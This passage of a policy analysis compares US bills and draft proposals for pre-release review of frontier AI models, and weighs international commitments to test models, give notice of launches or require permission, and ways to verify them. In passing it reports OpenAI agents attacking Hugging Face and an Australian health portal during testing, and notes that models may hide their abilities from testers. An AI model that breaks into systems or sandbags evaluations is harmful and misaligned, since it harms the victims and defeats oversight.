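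The NSA would have 30 days for its review. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes one possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could also release it if the government did not finish the review in time.

The bill therefore works as approval if the NSA answers in time and as notification with a waiting period if it doesn't. The word "recommendations" is misleading because a developer would usually have to follow them. The NSA would have a veto if it could recommend withholding a model altogether, but not if it could recommend only specific repairs, such as blocking a known jailbreak, which the developer could make before release. MeriTalk's account doesn't make clear which kind of recommendation the bill would allow, or whether a developer could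 challenge one in court.

The silence rule also gives officials a reason to make a recommendation, even a vague one. An official who still has doubts on day 59 can either let the deadline pass, which allows the release, or tell the developer to "strengthen cyber safeguards", which delays it. The developer might then struggle to show that it had complied. The bill would work better if each recommendation had to name a weakness and the test that would show the developer had fixed it.

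### A Senate draft: block first, then go to court

In September, Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee, were negotiating a different bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides and two other people who knew about the talks. The bill would let the government block the release of certain highly capable models that it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

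The senators had published no text by 14 September. They had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to test their models with government experts.

If officials can block a release first, they can act quickly on incomplete evidence, but the developer then has to sue while its model remains unreleased. The developer would start at a disadvantage, because American courts in such cases usually ask whether the agency acted reasonably on the evidence it had, rather than deciding the question afresh. Even if the developer won, the ruling might come too late. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra about ten weeks after the preview of GPT-5.6, so competitors could overtake a blocked model during a four-month case.

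### How merger notification works

Under American merger law, the government has long had to go to court to stop or undo a merger. Until 1976, the antitrust agencies often challenged mergers after the companies had combined, when it was hard to separate them. El Paso Natural Gas, for example, bought a competitor in 1957 and did not give it up until 1974. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore required companies to report large mergers in advance to the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department.

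The companies usually have to wait 30 days after filing, and may then complete the deal if neither agency has acted. If an agency has concerns, it can send a "second request" for documents and data before the 30 days end. The companies must then wait until they have substantially complied, and normally for another 30 days after that. For example, if two companies file on 1 March, receive a second request on 31 March and finish supplying the documents on 31 July, the agency has until 30 August to decide whether to sue.

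To block the merger, the agency has to ask a federal judge for an injunction and show that the merger is likely to harm competition. Companies often abandon a deal at this point rather than fight the case. If the agency lets the deadline pass, it can still sue after the merger, so its silence does not mean it found the deal lawful.

The second request would be especially useful for AI. It pauses the waiting period only if the agency asks for information, and the companies can restart the period by answering. An agency reviewing a frontier model could ask for the developer's jailbreak logs and have time to read them, but could not extend the wait indefinitely by doing nothing.

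### Anthropic's draft: the government must sue

Anthropic shared a private draft bill with members of Congress in the autumn of 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary dated 5 November, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

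Developers would also have to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and would have 72 hours to tell the department about any imminent risk of the listed kinds.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits, since the Commerce Department had taken its newest models off the market without going to court. But the limits would protect any developer from an arbitrary decision, because a judge would see evidence from both sides and the government would have to state the danger precisely enough to prove it.

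A judge would find it hard to decide how likely the harm has to be. A 5% chance of an attack that causes $20 billion in damage has an expected cost of $1 billion, even though the attack probably won't happen. The developer could release that model if the judge required harm to be probable, but a judge who accepted any real possibility of harm might block most frontier models. Baker Botts points out that the incidents leading developers have disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion, so a judge would have no past case as a guide.

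Baker Botts mentions no waiting period either. The draft seems to copy the last step of merger control, the lawsuit, but not the notice and 30-day wait that give the agency time to prepare one. If so, the department would have to build its case before a launch date chosen by the developer.

Mandatory testing could supply some of the evidence. In June 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory tests by CAISI, which would ensure that the government saw a model even if its developer preferred to keep it private. But a testing requirement would not by itself give anyone the power to stop a release.

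### The day-20 finding under each proposal

In the invented case, the developer submits its model on day 0 and plans to launch it on day 30. Testers find the cyber bypass on day 20.

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have until day 30 to recommend a repair or extend its review to day 60. If the NSA recommended on day 25 that the developer close the bypass, and the developer did so by day 28, the launch could go ahead on time. But if the repair counted as a substantial modification, the developer might have to submit the model again and wait until day 58, or day 88 with an extension. The Commerce Department's rules would need to exempt such repairs, or developers would have a reason not to fix small weaknesses.

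Under the Senate draft, officials would have to block the model before day 30 to prevent the launch. A blocked model would presumably stay off the market until officials lifted the block or a court overruled them. The reported terms don't require developers to notify anyone before a launch, so officials might not know about the bypass unless the final bill also required testing.

Under Anthropic's draft, a registered evaluator who considered the bypass an imminent risk would have to report it by day 23. The Commerce Department would then have a week to get a court order. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within days, before a fuller hearing. But the department would have to link the bypass to more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties. If the evaluator thought the bypass was serious but below that threshold, nobody would have to tell the department about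 it before the launch.

| Question | American AI Security Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act to stop the launch? | The NSA, by recommending a repair | The government, by blocking the model; reports name no agency | The Commerce Department, by persuading a judge |
| By when? | Day 30, or day 60 with an extension | No reported deadline, so day 30 in practice | No reported deadline, so day 30 in practice |
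| What if nobody acts? | The developer may launch | The developer may probably launch | The developer may launch |
| Who has to go to court? | Not reported | The developer, to lift the block | The Commerce Department, to get one |

None of the three bills would keep a model off the market just because officials had failed to respond. Congress chose the opposite rule for drugs in 1962 and for new chemicals in 2016.

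### Emergency orders and kill switches

Two other House bills, both introduced on 23 July 2026, concern emergencies more than ordinary releases. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when releasing it. As in California, nobody would have to approve the report. Large developers would also need to keep a current disclosure statement on file, but it would only identify the company, its owners and its contacts.

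However, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm thresholds are almost the same as those in Anthropic's draft. The power covers development and internal use as well as deployment, so the secretary could block a launch or halt training.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. But the developer generally could not go to court until the secretary issued a final order. If the secretary issued a provisional order on day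 29 of the invented case, the model could stay off the market until day 74 without a judge reviewing the evidence.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid this limit by giving another reason, such as foreign espionage. Congress would need to close that gap to prevent a repeat of June.

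The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, provides no check before release. Companies would have to maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after an incident outside testing, such as unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. A company could ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force, and the request would count as refused if the department did not reply within five days.

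The bill covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this threshold could exclude a new model during its first months on sale, unless officials counted revenue from earlier versions. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the bill also might not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

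### What could pass

All the House bills were still in committee in late November, and any that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Lieu wanted a vote on his bill before then. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. As introduced, the bill would override state laws on AI safety reports, audits and incidents, but the new version would override only the weaker ones.

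Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Thune and Cruz will no longer control the Senate's agenda, and their draft may change or be dropped. President Trump can still veto bills the new Congress passes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but calls their scope and timing uncertain. It also describes a much stricter bill by Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, which would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to oversee it.

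### Is a release permit a prior restraint?

A law that requires permission to release a model could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, in which the government stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required a censor's approval before anyone showed a film. The Court held that a film censor must bear the burden of proof and must, within a short fixed time, either grant the licence or go to court for a prompt decision.

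It is unclear whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, partly because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read a model's weights for that purpose, so the ruling may not extend to them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in an early ruling against the chatbot company Character.AI, was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The government could argue that it was regulating a model's capabilities, such as breaking into a network, rather than the ideas in its output. That argument is weaker when the text itself is dangerous, such as instructions for making a toxin.

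If the rule for film censors did apply, Anthropic's draft would satisfy it best, because it requires the government to go to court and prove its case. The American AI Security Act allows release after a fixed period, but apparently wouldn't make the NSA go to court to enforce its recommendations. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders look most vulnerable, since they can delay ordinary court review for weeks. A developer could still immediately challenge the law itself in court as unconstitutional.

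### Who would do the reviews?

The NSA is far larger than CAISI and has deep expertise in hacking, but it would probably need help from other agencies to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Gottheimer argues that private testers cannot replace the government because they lack capacity and security clearances. If there were too few reviewers, his bill would allow models to be released unexamined once the deadline passed.

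CAISI is in a weaker position. Congress has never formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft, which Obernolte and Trahan published in June, would have authorized CAISI, along with funding of $100 million a year (ten times its budget) for three years. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft but contains no such provision.

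The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations, which are private assessors licensed by the Commerce Department and hired by the largest developers. An assessor would report on a developer at least every six months. This would expand assessment capacity faster than government hiring, but the assessor would depend on fees from the company it was judging. The department would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. The bill would also protect assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so the threat of losing their licence would be their main reason to be strict.

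### Would the rules favour large developers?

Large developers may accept regulation partly because it burdens smaller competitors more. A review that costs $5 million in staff and lawyers takes 0.01% of a developer's revenue if it earns $50 billion a year, but 10% if it earns $50 million. Waiting 60 days to sell a product is also harder for a company with only one product.

The usual remedy is to exempt small companies. Anthropic's draft is based on its published framework, which covers only companies that develop very large models and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. This protects start-ups, but a small company could also build a dangerous model, especially if cheaper training methods spread.

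The FRONTIER Act handles this better by adding duties as companies grow. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), ongoing assessments apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But the secretary could issue an emergency order to any company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue. A small developer would avoid most of the paperwork but could still be stopped from releasing a model that threatened imminent catastrophe.

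### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the former White House adviser Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research, instead of to individual models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The size of a model's main training run is an increasingly poor guide to what the model can do, because developers can improve the model afterwards or let it compute for longer when it answers. A spending threshold would identify the leading developers more reliably and exempt a university or small company that trained one large model.

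Their other main argument is that many of the risks don't depend on a release. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months, fail to protect its weights from theft, or let it help design its successor. The attack on Hugging Face supports this point. The models that carried it out were still in testing, so a rule about releases would not have prevented it. Regulators who examined the company's security and testing practices would have had a better chance of preventing it.

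But a well-run company can still produce a model that is too dangerous to release. If its testers find a serious bypass on day 20, a good report on the company's general practices does not settle whether the model should launch on day 30. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach also depends on dangerous capabilities staying expensive to develop. If they become cheap, more of the risk will come from companies below the spending threshold.

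Congress could regulate both the company and the model. If an assessor examining a very large developer's practices concluded that one of its models posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act would give the assessor 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. If the assessor reached that conclusion ten days before a planned launch, the secretary would know at least a week before the launch and could stop it.

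## Which model states could credibly promise one another

Governments could promise one another to have new models tested, to give notice of launches, or to keep dangerous models off the market until a regulator permits their release. The last promise would protect other countries most, but governments would have the strongest reasons to break it.

### What makes a promise credible

Other states can rely on a government's promise if that government has the legal power to keep it, would face consequences for breaking it, and would not give its rivals a large lead by keeping it.

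Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. It can tie its hands by ensuring that it will be worse off later if it doesn't follow through, for instance because voters who heard the promise would be angry. Or it can sink costs by spending money in advance, for instance on mobilizing troops. In his mathematical model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, and they never bluff with either signal, though he acknowledges that real leaders sometimes do.

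A government ties its hands when it passes a licensing law that only the legislature can repeal, and sinks costs when it builds a testing institute. Britain's spending on UK AISI shows that the government takes testing seriously, but that money is already spent, so the government would lose nothing more by ignoring the institute's findings.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* covers costs that a government pays in instalments and costs that it can later reduce. In Quek's experiments, even low reducible costs could make a signal more credible. States could apply this by paying in advance for a shared testing centre that each state may use only while it keeps its promises.

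In Fearon's model of threats and commitments in foreign policy, voters may punish a leader who backs down, but they may not do so over AI. President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Some of his supporters might reward him for abandoning an agreement to license models.

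The price of a breach also depends on whether anyone notices it. Let *g* be what a state gains by breaking its promise, *K* what it loses if the others find out, and *q* the probability that they do. The state has a reason to keep the promise when

*q* × *K* > *g*.

Suppose a state would lose 50 units if it were caught breaking a promise. If launching a model without notice gains it only 5, a chance of discovery above 10% is enough to deter it. If skipping a promised review gains it 60, even certain discovery is not enough. States that want a promise to require approval to be credible therefore have to raise the penalty or reduce the gain.

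How much a developer loses by waiting for a review depends partly on whether its rivals wait too. A 60-day review would take up most of the ten weeks between OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 and the launch of GPT-6 Astra. If American and Chinese developers both waited, neither would overtake the other, but each government would have to believe that the other's developers were waiting. The strategic loss may be smaller than it looks, because developers could still use their models internally under a rule that only restricts release, and would mainly lose revenue and customers.

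### A promise to test

An advisory clause might read, "Our developers will be tested and will receive the findings." States made a similar promise about the environment in the Espoo Convention of 1991. A country planning a project that could harm a neighbour, such as a nuclear power station, must assess the likely damage and consult the neighbour after showing it the assessment. The country must then take "due account" of the assessment and the neighbour's comments and explain its final decision, but the neighbour cannot veto the project.

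The convention's parties have a committee that examines complaints, and they have found several breaches. In 2008, after a complaint from Romania, they decided to caution Ukraine over a shipping canal through the Danube delta. Lithuania complained in 2011 about a nuclear plant that Belarus was building some 50 kilometres from Vilnius. In 2019 the parties found that Belarus had broken the convention, partly because it had not adequately justified its choice of site. The finding did not stop the plant, and its first reactor began supplying electricity the following year.

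The AI clause would give other states even less than the Espoo Convention does, because the findings would go only to the developer. A better clause would also require the home state to send the other governments a summary of serious findings and the developer's reasons for launching. The summary would have to leave out how the bypass worked.

The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, which the United States, the UK and the EU signed, contains a weak promise of testing. Its parties must require tests before a system's first use "where appropriate", and each government can decide when that is.

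### A promise to give notice

Under a notification clause, each state would promise that it will be told before any model is launched and that it will tell the other states. States that subscribe to the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 make a similar promise about ballistic missiles and space rockets. Before a launch or test flight, they tell the other subscribers the general class of the vehicle, the period in which it may take off, the launch area and the planned direction. These notices make it less likely that another country will mistake a test for an attack, but the countries that receive them cannot forbid the launch.

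More than 140 states have subscribed, but the Code is not legally binding and China has not subscribed. The subscribers exchange notices through a restricted website, so outsiders cannot calculate how often they comply, but the early record was poor. The United States subscribed at the start but sent no notices until around 2010. Russia suspended its own in 2008, complaining that others were not sending theirs.

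Direct agreements between rivals have lasted better. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range missiles. In 2023, Russia suspended New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, but said it would keep sending these notices. China gave the United States advance notice of a missile test over the Pacific in September 2024. Governments seem willing to warn rivals of a launch even when they will agree to little else, probably because the warning requires them to give up almost nothing and protects them too.

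An AI notice could contain similar information: the developer, the planned release date, whether the developer will publish the weights, and whether tests found dangerous capabilities above an agreed level. It wouldn't need to reveal the test questions or how the developer trained the model. A state could hardly hide a failure to give notice, because everyone would see the new public model. It could more easily send a false or empty notice.

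In the invented case, other governments would know by day 0 that a model was due for release on day 30. If the notice covered test results, the home state would have to update it on day 20. Banks and hospitals abroad could then use the last ten days to strengthen their defences, though they couldn't delay the release.

### A promise to require permission

The approval clause would read: "No covered model is released here without our permission." Its nearest precedent is the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, which covers trade in living genetically modified organisms. Before the first shipment of a modified seed for planting, for example, the importing country must receive a notice with information about the risks. It then has 270 days to approve the import, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. Its silence "shall not imply its consent". The Protocol also lets a country refuse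 an import when the science is uncertain.

The Protocol has more than 170 parties, including China, the EU and the UK. The United States, a leading producer of modified crops, never joined. More than a decade after the Protocol took effect, only about half of the parties reported having all the necessary laws and procedures in place. The negotiators also exempted shipments of grain for food, animal feed or processing from the permission procedure, so that procedure doesn't cover much of the trade.

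Under the Protocol, the country that would bear the risk decides whether to accept it. The AI clause would leave that decision to the developer's home state. An importing country can stop a sack of seeds at the port, but not a downloaded file of weights or an attacker abroad who uses a hosted model, so it would have to rely on a foreign regulator, which may care more about its own industry.

The word "covered" could create a further gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares national rules but leaves out defence and national security, which it describes as areas that AI laws often exempt and unpublished rules often govern. A government could keep its promise about commercial models while its armed forces gave a more dangerous model to an ally.

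### What four governments could promise today

The table judges the three clauses against the laws and practices of December 2026.

| State | Testing | Notice before launch | Permission before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Only for developers that agree | Not reliably without a new law | Not reliably without a new law |
| China | For public services, though the published tests omit dangerous capabilities | For most public services, and perhaps for major open-weight models | For public chatbots, but not for open weights |
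| EU | Yes, though developers may run the tests themselves | Only partly, because the main report may arrive on launch day | Not without changing the AI Act |
| UK | Only for developers that agree | Not without a new law | Not without a new law |

The United States matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American. Its government showed in June that it can hold back a model, but the legal basis was doubtful, and the aim was to keep Anthropic's models from foreign military intelligence, not to protect other countries from them. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), approved American institutions got the more specialized model first when the government relaxed the controls.

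A president could promise other states that the voluntary reviews will continue, but could also revoke the order behind them. An earlier order that required developers to report test results has already been revoked. A statute would bind the United States more firmly, though a law requiring approval before release would face the constitutional objections described earlier. A treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties before.

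China has the most experience of withholding permission, but outsiders cannot easily tell when its officials stop applying an unwritten rule. It also has more to lose than the United States from a rule about published weights, because companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI use them to win customers abroad. The automatic export licences it offered in October for open-source releases suggest that it doesn't want to slow them down. China could promise notice of these releases much more easily, since the rules that provide the licences already require companies to report them.

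The EU can commit itself most credibly, because changing the AI Act takes the agreement of the European Parliament and most member governments. The Act also applies to American companies that sell in Europe, and it lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. The EU could therefore credibly promise other states advance notice if it moved the deadline for the Model Report to, say, two weeks before launch. It has few frontier developers of its own to restrain, so other states would value its promise mainly for the influence its market gives it over American developers.

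Parliament could give UK AISI the power to block releases in a single act, but a later government with a majority could repeal it just as easily. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American owner could launch a model from California. Other states would therefore have little reason to rely on a British approval rule unless the United States cooperated.

### The regulator that never refuses

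A state that promises to require approval before release might keep that promise by approving every model its own developers submit. The requirement would then reassure foreigners without protecting them, and official approval would help the developers sell their models.

The Boeing 737 MAX was a serious case of misplaced trust in aviation. American regulators had left much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees, and other countries largely relied on the American certificate. Two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, while the United States waited until 13 March. European regulators later insisted on examining the plane themselves before they let it fly again.

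A strict regulator can still have a high approval rate. Developers may repair their models during the review or, like device makers, not submit those with no hope of approval.

Refusals are also too rare to reveal much in the first year. Suppose a careful regulator would refuse 10% of models and a compliant one would refuse none. The chance that the careful regulator approves 12 models in a row is

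0.9¹² ≈ 28%.

After 12 approvals and no refusals, an observer who initially thought a regulator equally likely to be careful or to approve everything would still see a 22% chance that it was careful. But if a careful regulator required repairs to half the models, the chance that it would approve 12 without requiring any would be only about 1 in 4,000. States should therefore ask each other for lists of the repairs they have required, which are far more informative than the number of refusals. Each entry would need to describe the weakness and the result of the retest, because a regulator could pad its list with trivial repairs.

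### Certifying regulators instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization to judge whether national regulators are doing their job. It would certify countries, not companies or individual models. To be certified, a country would need both the agreed rules in its law and the capacity to enforce them.

In one version of the plan, each country would license the development and deployment of models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Data centres would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed developers. National regulators would do the inspections, though a small country could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf.

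The penalty would be trade restrictions. Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified countries and goods made using those countries' AI, and could stop selling them advanced chips. The United States can already impose a similar penalty in aviation by barring a country's airlines if the country's regulator doesn't meet international standards.

Countries often hesitate to punish a breach because each would rather another country bore the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to write the trade restrictions into their own law as a condition of certification. The restrictions would then apply automatically unless governments agreed to change the rules. This raises *K* in the earlier inequality. But if an important market left the system, others might follow, and the automatic penalties could collapse.

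The United States would be the hardest case. If it had no adequate licensing law, certified countries would have to stop buying American AI. A European ban would hurt American developers, but it would also deprive European companies of the best models, so the US government might reasonably expect Europe to back down. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether engineers had used an uncertified model to design a car. The proposal acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods.

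The precedents Trager and colleagues cite give their proposal modest support. The Financial Action Task Force, which judges countries' defences against money laundering, found 76% compliance with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. It also checks separately whether the rules work in practice, against 11 intended outcomes. A similar check would be useful for detecting an AI regulator that approves everything. But Trager and colleagues note that nobody can easily measure whether money laundering itself has fallen. They also cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite vastly more passengers. Better aircraft and navigation must explain part of that fall.

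States might also use the organization to learn the secrets of rivals' laboratories. Under the proposal, national regulators would stand between the organization and the most advanced companies, so foreign inspectors wouldn't need to examine those companies. This protects secrets but makes it harder to detect a regulator covering for its industry. Close allies could start with a smaller club because they already share more information, but a club without China would leave out the country whose promises its members found hardest to trust.

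Some foundations for such a system already exist. One indicator in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* is whether a country's accreditation body belongs to an international recognition arrangement, whose members accept each other's accredited certificates. Membership is evidence that a country can vouch for a laboratory's competence, but not that the country would stop its leading company from launching a profitable model.

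### Notice for every model, permission for a few

States could combine notification and approval. Each state would notify the others before the launch of any frontier model, perhaps 30 days ahead, but a launch would need that state's permission only if tests put the model above an agreed level of risk.

Fewer models would have to wait for permission, so regulators could concentrate their experts on the ones that did. In the earlier example, a regulator that could review only 8 of 12 models a year built up a queue. If only 3 of the 12 needed permission, there would be no queue.

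The few models above the level would also be the most valuable, so a government would gain more by breaking its promise on each of them. But the promise would be easier to believe because a government would often have its own reasons to do what it promised. A model that can break into foreign hospitals can also break into domestic ones. In June 2026 the American government restricted Anthropic's models though no treaty required it to, and China partly justified its October export proposal by citing the danger of AI-written malicious code.

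States would have to agree on the level at which a model needs permission and on how to measure it. If permission starts at a score of 50, developers will have a strong reason to submit models that score 49. Testing also has a margin of error, and models may hide their abilities. The clause could require permission whenever the margin of error around a score reached the agreed level, or when the tests were incomplete. If the home state did not respond, the most doubtful models would then stay off the market, while ordinary ones could launch on time.

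In the invented case, the developer might give notice on day 0 with early results below the level. The bypass found on day 20 could raise the risk above the level, even though the model's skills had not changed. The home state would then have to correct its notice and bar the launch until the developer closed the bypass or showed that the remaining risk was acceptable. For this to work, the level has to account for both what users can get from the model with its safeguards in place and what the model can do without them.

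A fixed limit wouldn't stay selective for long. If every new flagship model matched Astra's hacking skills, they would all need permission within a year or two. Developers would then press their governments to raise the limit. Sometimes that would be justified, for example because defenders had fixed the flaws that the models could exploit. The treaty should require the states to agree on any increase, or each could weaken its promise by redefining risk.

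### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The American and Chinese governments began a dialogue on AI in autumn 2026. They have discussed incidents and planned to discuss testing, but there is no public report that either has promised to require permission before a model is launched.

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries would hold another round in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In early October, Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) reported that the United States would propose such a system.

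On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before their release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was describing plans for the coming meeting in Shenzhen. Sharing methods would be useful, especially for China, whose published tests don't measure hacking skill. But it would fall short of the advisory clause, because neither country would have promised to test anything.

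Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month. Trump said they both favoured at least minimal safeguards, but they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement included this. An unwritten understanding does little to bind either side, since each can later give its own version of what it agreed to.

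The incident channel comes closest to one of the three promises, the notification clause, but its notice would follow an accident instead of preceding a launch. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their main AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when an incident is serious enough to tell the other country. He suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country could be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

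The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's trigger if any of the computers were in China or the United States, but it might not meet Chan's, because nobody reported serious physical harm. A bilateral channel would also leave out victims in other countries. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government health portals, and neither the United States nor China would have to tell it about the next attack.

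### First step or ceiling?

Supporters of weak promises can point to the treaties that protect the ozone layer. In 1985 governments agreed to little more than research and sharing information. Two years later they promised to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. Regular notices about AI could likewise give officials shared definitions, working contacts and a record of whether the other side tells the truth. Trager and colleagues also recommend considering whether to start with a few states and expand later.

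The Hague Code is a less encouraging example. More than two decades after its adoption, it still consists mainly of commitments to give notices and declarations, while several countries have built larger and better missiles. Governments can use a modest agreement to claim that they have dealt with a problem, and developers can cite it as the international standard when a parliament considers stricter rules. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the American-Chinese relationship allows, according to VOA.

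The two histories differ partly because companies found substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, which made the stricter promises cheaper to keep. Nobody has a comparable substitute for a more capable AI model. A few years of accurate notices could change the minds of governments that reject approval because they doubt each other's honesty. Accurate notices won't help if governments reject approval because they want to stay ahead, and might confirm how close the rival is.

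If a treaty starts by requiring only notification, its terms can make it more likely that states will later go further. The Espoo Convention and the Cartagena Protocol allow their parties to adopt stricter rules of their own. An AI agreement could do the same. It could also set a date, perhaps two years after the first notices, by which governments must vote in public on whether to require approval for the most dangerous models.

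## How each promise could be verified

A foreign government can easily check whether another state kept a promise to notify it before a model's release. It is harder to check whether the developer released the same model that the testers examined, and hardest to check whether a regulator would ever refuse to approve a dangerous model.

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns limits on training rather than release. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and secret data centres, from satellite images to chips that report their own misuse. It leaves methods for checking agreed safety tests to later work.

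### Did the tests take place, and did they matter?

If a state promises that its developers will have their models tested, other states need evidence that competent testers examined the released model and that their findings reached someone who could delay the launch. The testing institute could provide much of this evidence in a signed record of the test dates, the hours worked, its access to the model and the executive who received its report.

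The testers should provide the record, not the developer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that self-reported results are easy to obtain but provide very little confidence on their own. Outside testing also relies almost entirely on trust, because a developer could show the testers a weaker model than the one it sells. The two models can also differ without any intent to deceive, since developers often modify a model between outside testing and release.

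Once the model is on sale, another state can repeat some of the tests through an ordinary account. Suppose the institute reported that the model completed 40% of 200 hacking tasks, and a foreign team finds that the released version completes 52% of another 200 of equal difficulty. If the tested and released versions were equally capable, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. With only 50 tasks in each test, it would arise about 23% of the time, so it would be weak evidence that the versions differ. The foreign team would also have to allow for any safeguards that were off in one test and on in the other.

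A dishonest developer might recognize the foreign team by its questions or internet address and give it specially prepared answers. The team should therefore use accounts that the developer can't link to a government.

Other states can hardly tell whether a finding influenced the decision. A developer that repairs a weakness may have already planned the repair. One that releases the model without a repair may have studied the finding and reasonably rejected it, or its executives may never have read it. The best proxy is a published reply to each finding, as under a "comply or explain" rule. Other states can count the replies and retry any attack the developer says it has blocked.

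The developer could still press the institute to drop an embarrassing finding before anyone counted it. The institute could make that harder by giving its foreign counterparts the number of serious findings on the same day it reports those findings to the developer.

### Was the notice early enough?

Checking a promise to notify other states mainly means comparing the date they received notice with the date the model was released. The release date of a public product is easy to establish, because customers and journalists start using the product at once.

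The agreement has to define what counts as a launch. The preview of GPT-5.6, for example, came 12 days before the government cleared a broad launch, so a notice sent six days before the preview would have come at least 18 days before the broad launch. If the deadline were set by the first access by anyone outside the company, a developer could not delay the notice by calling a large launch a preview.

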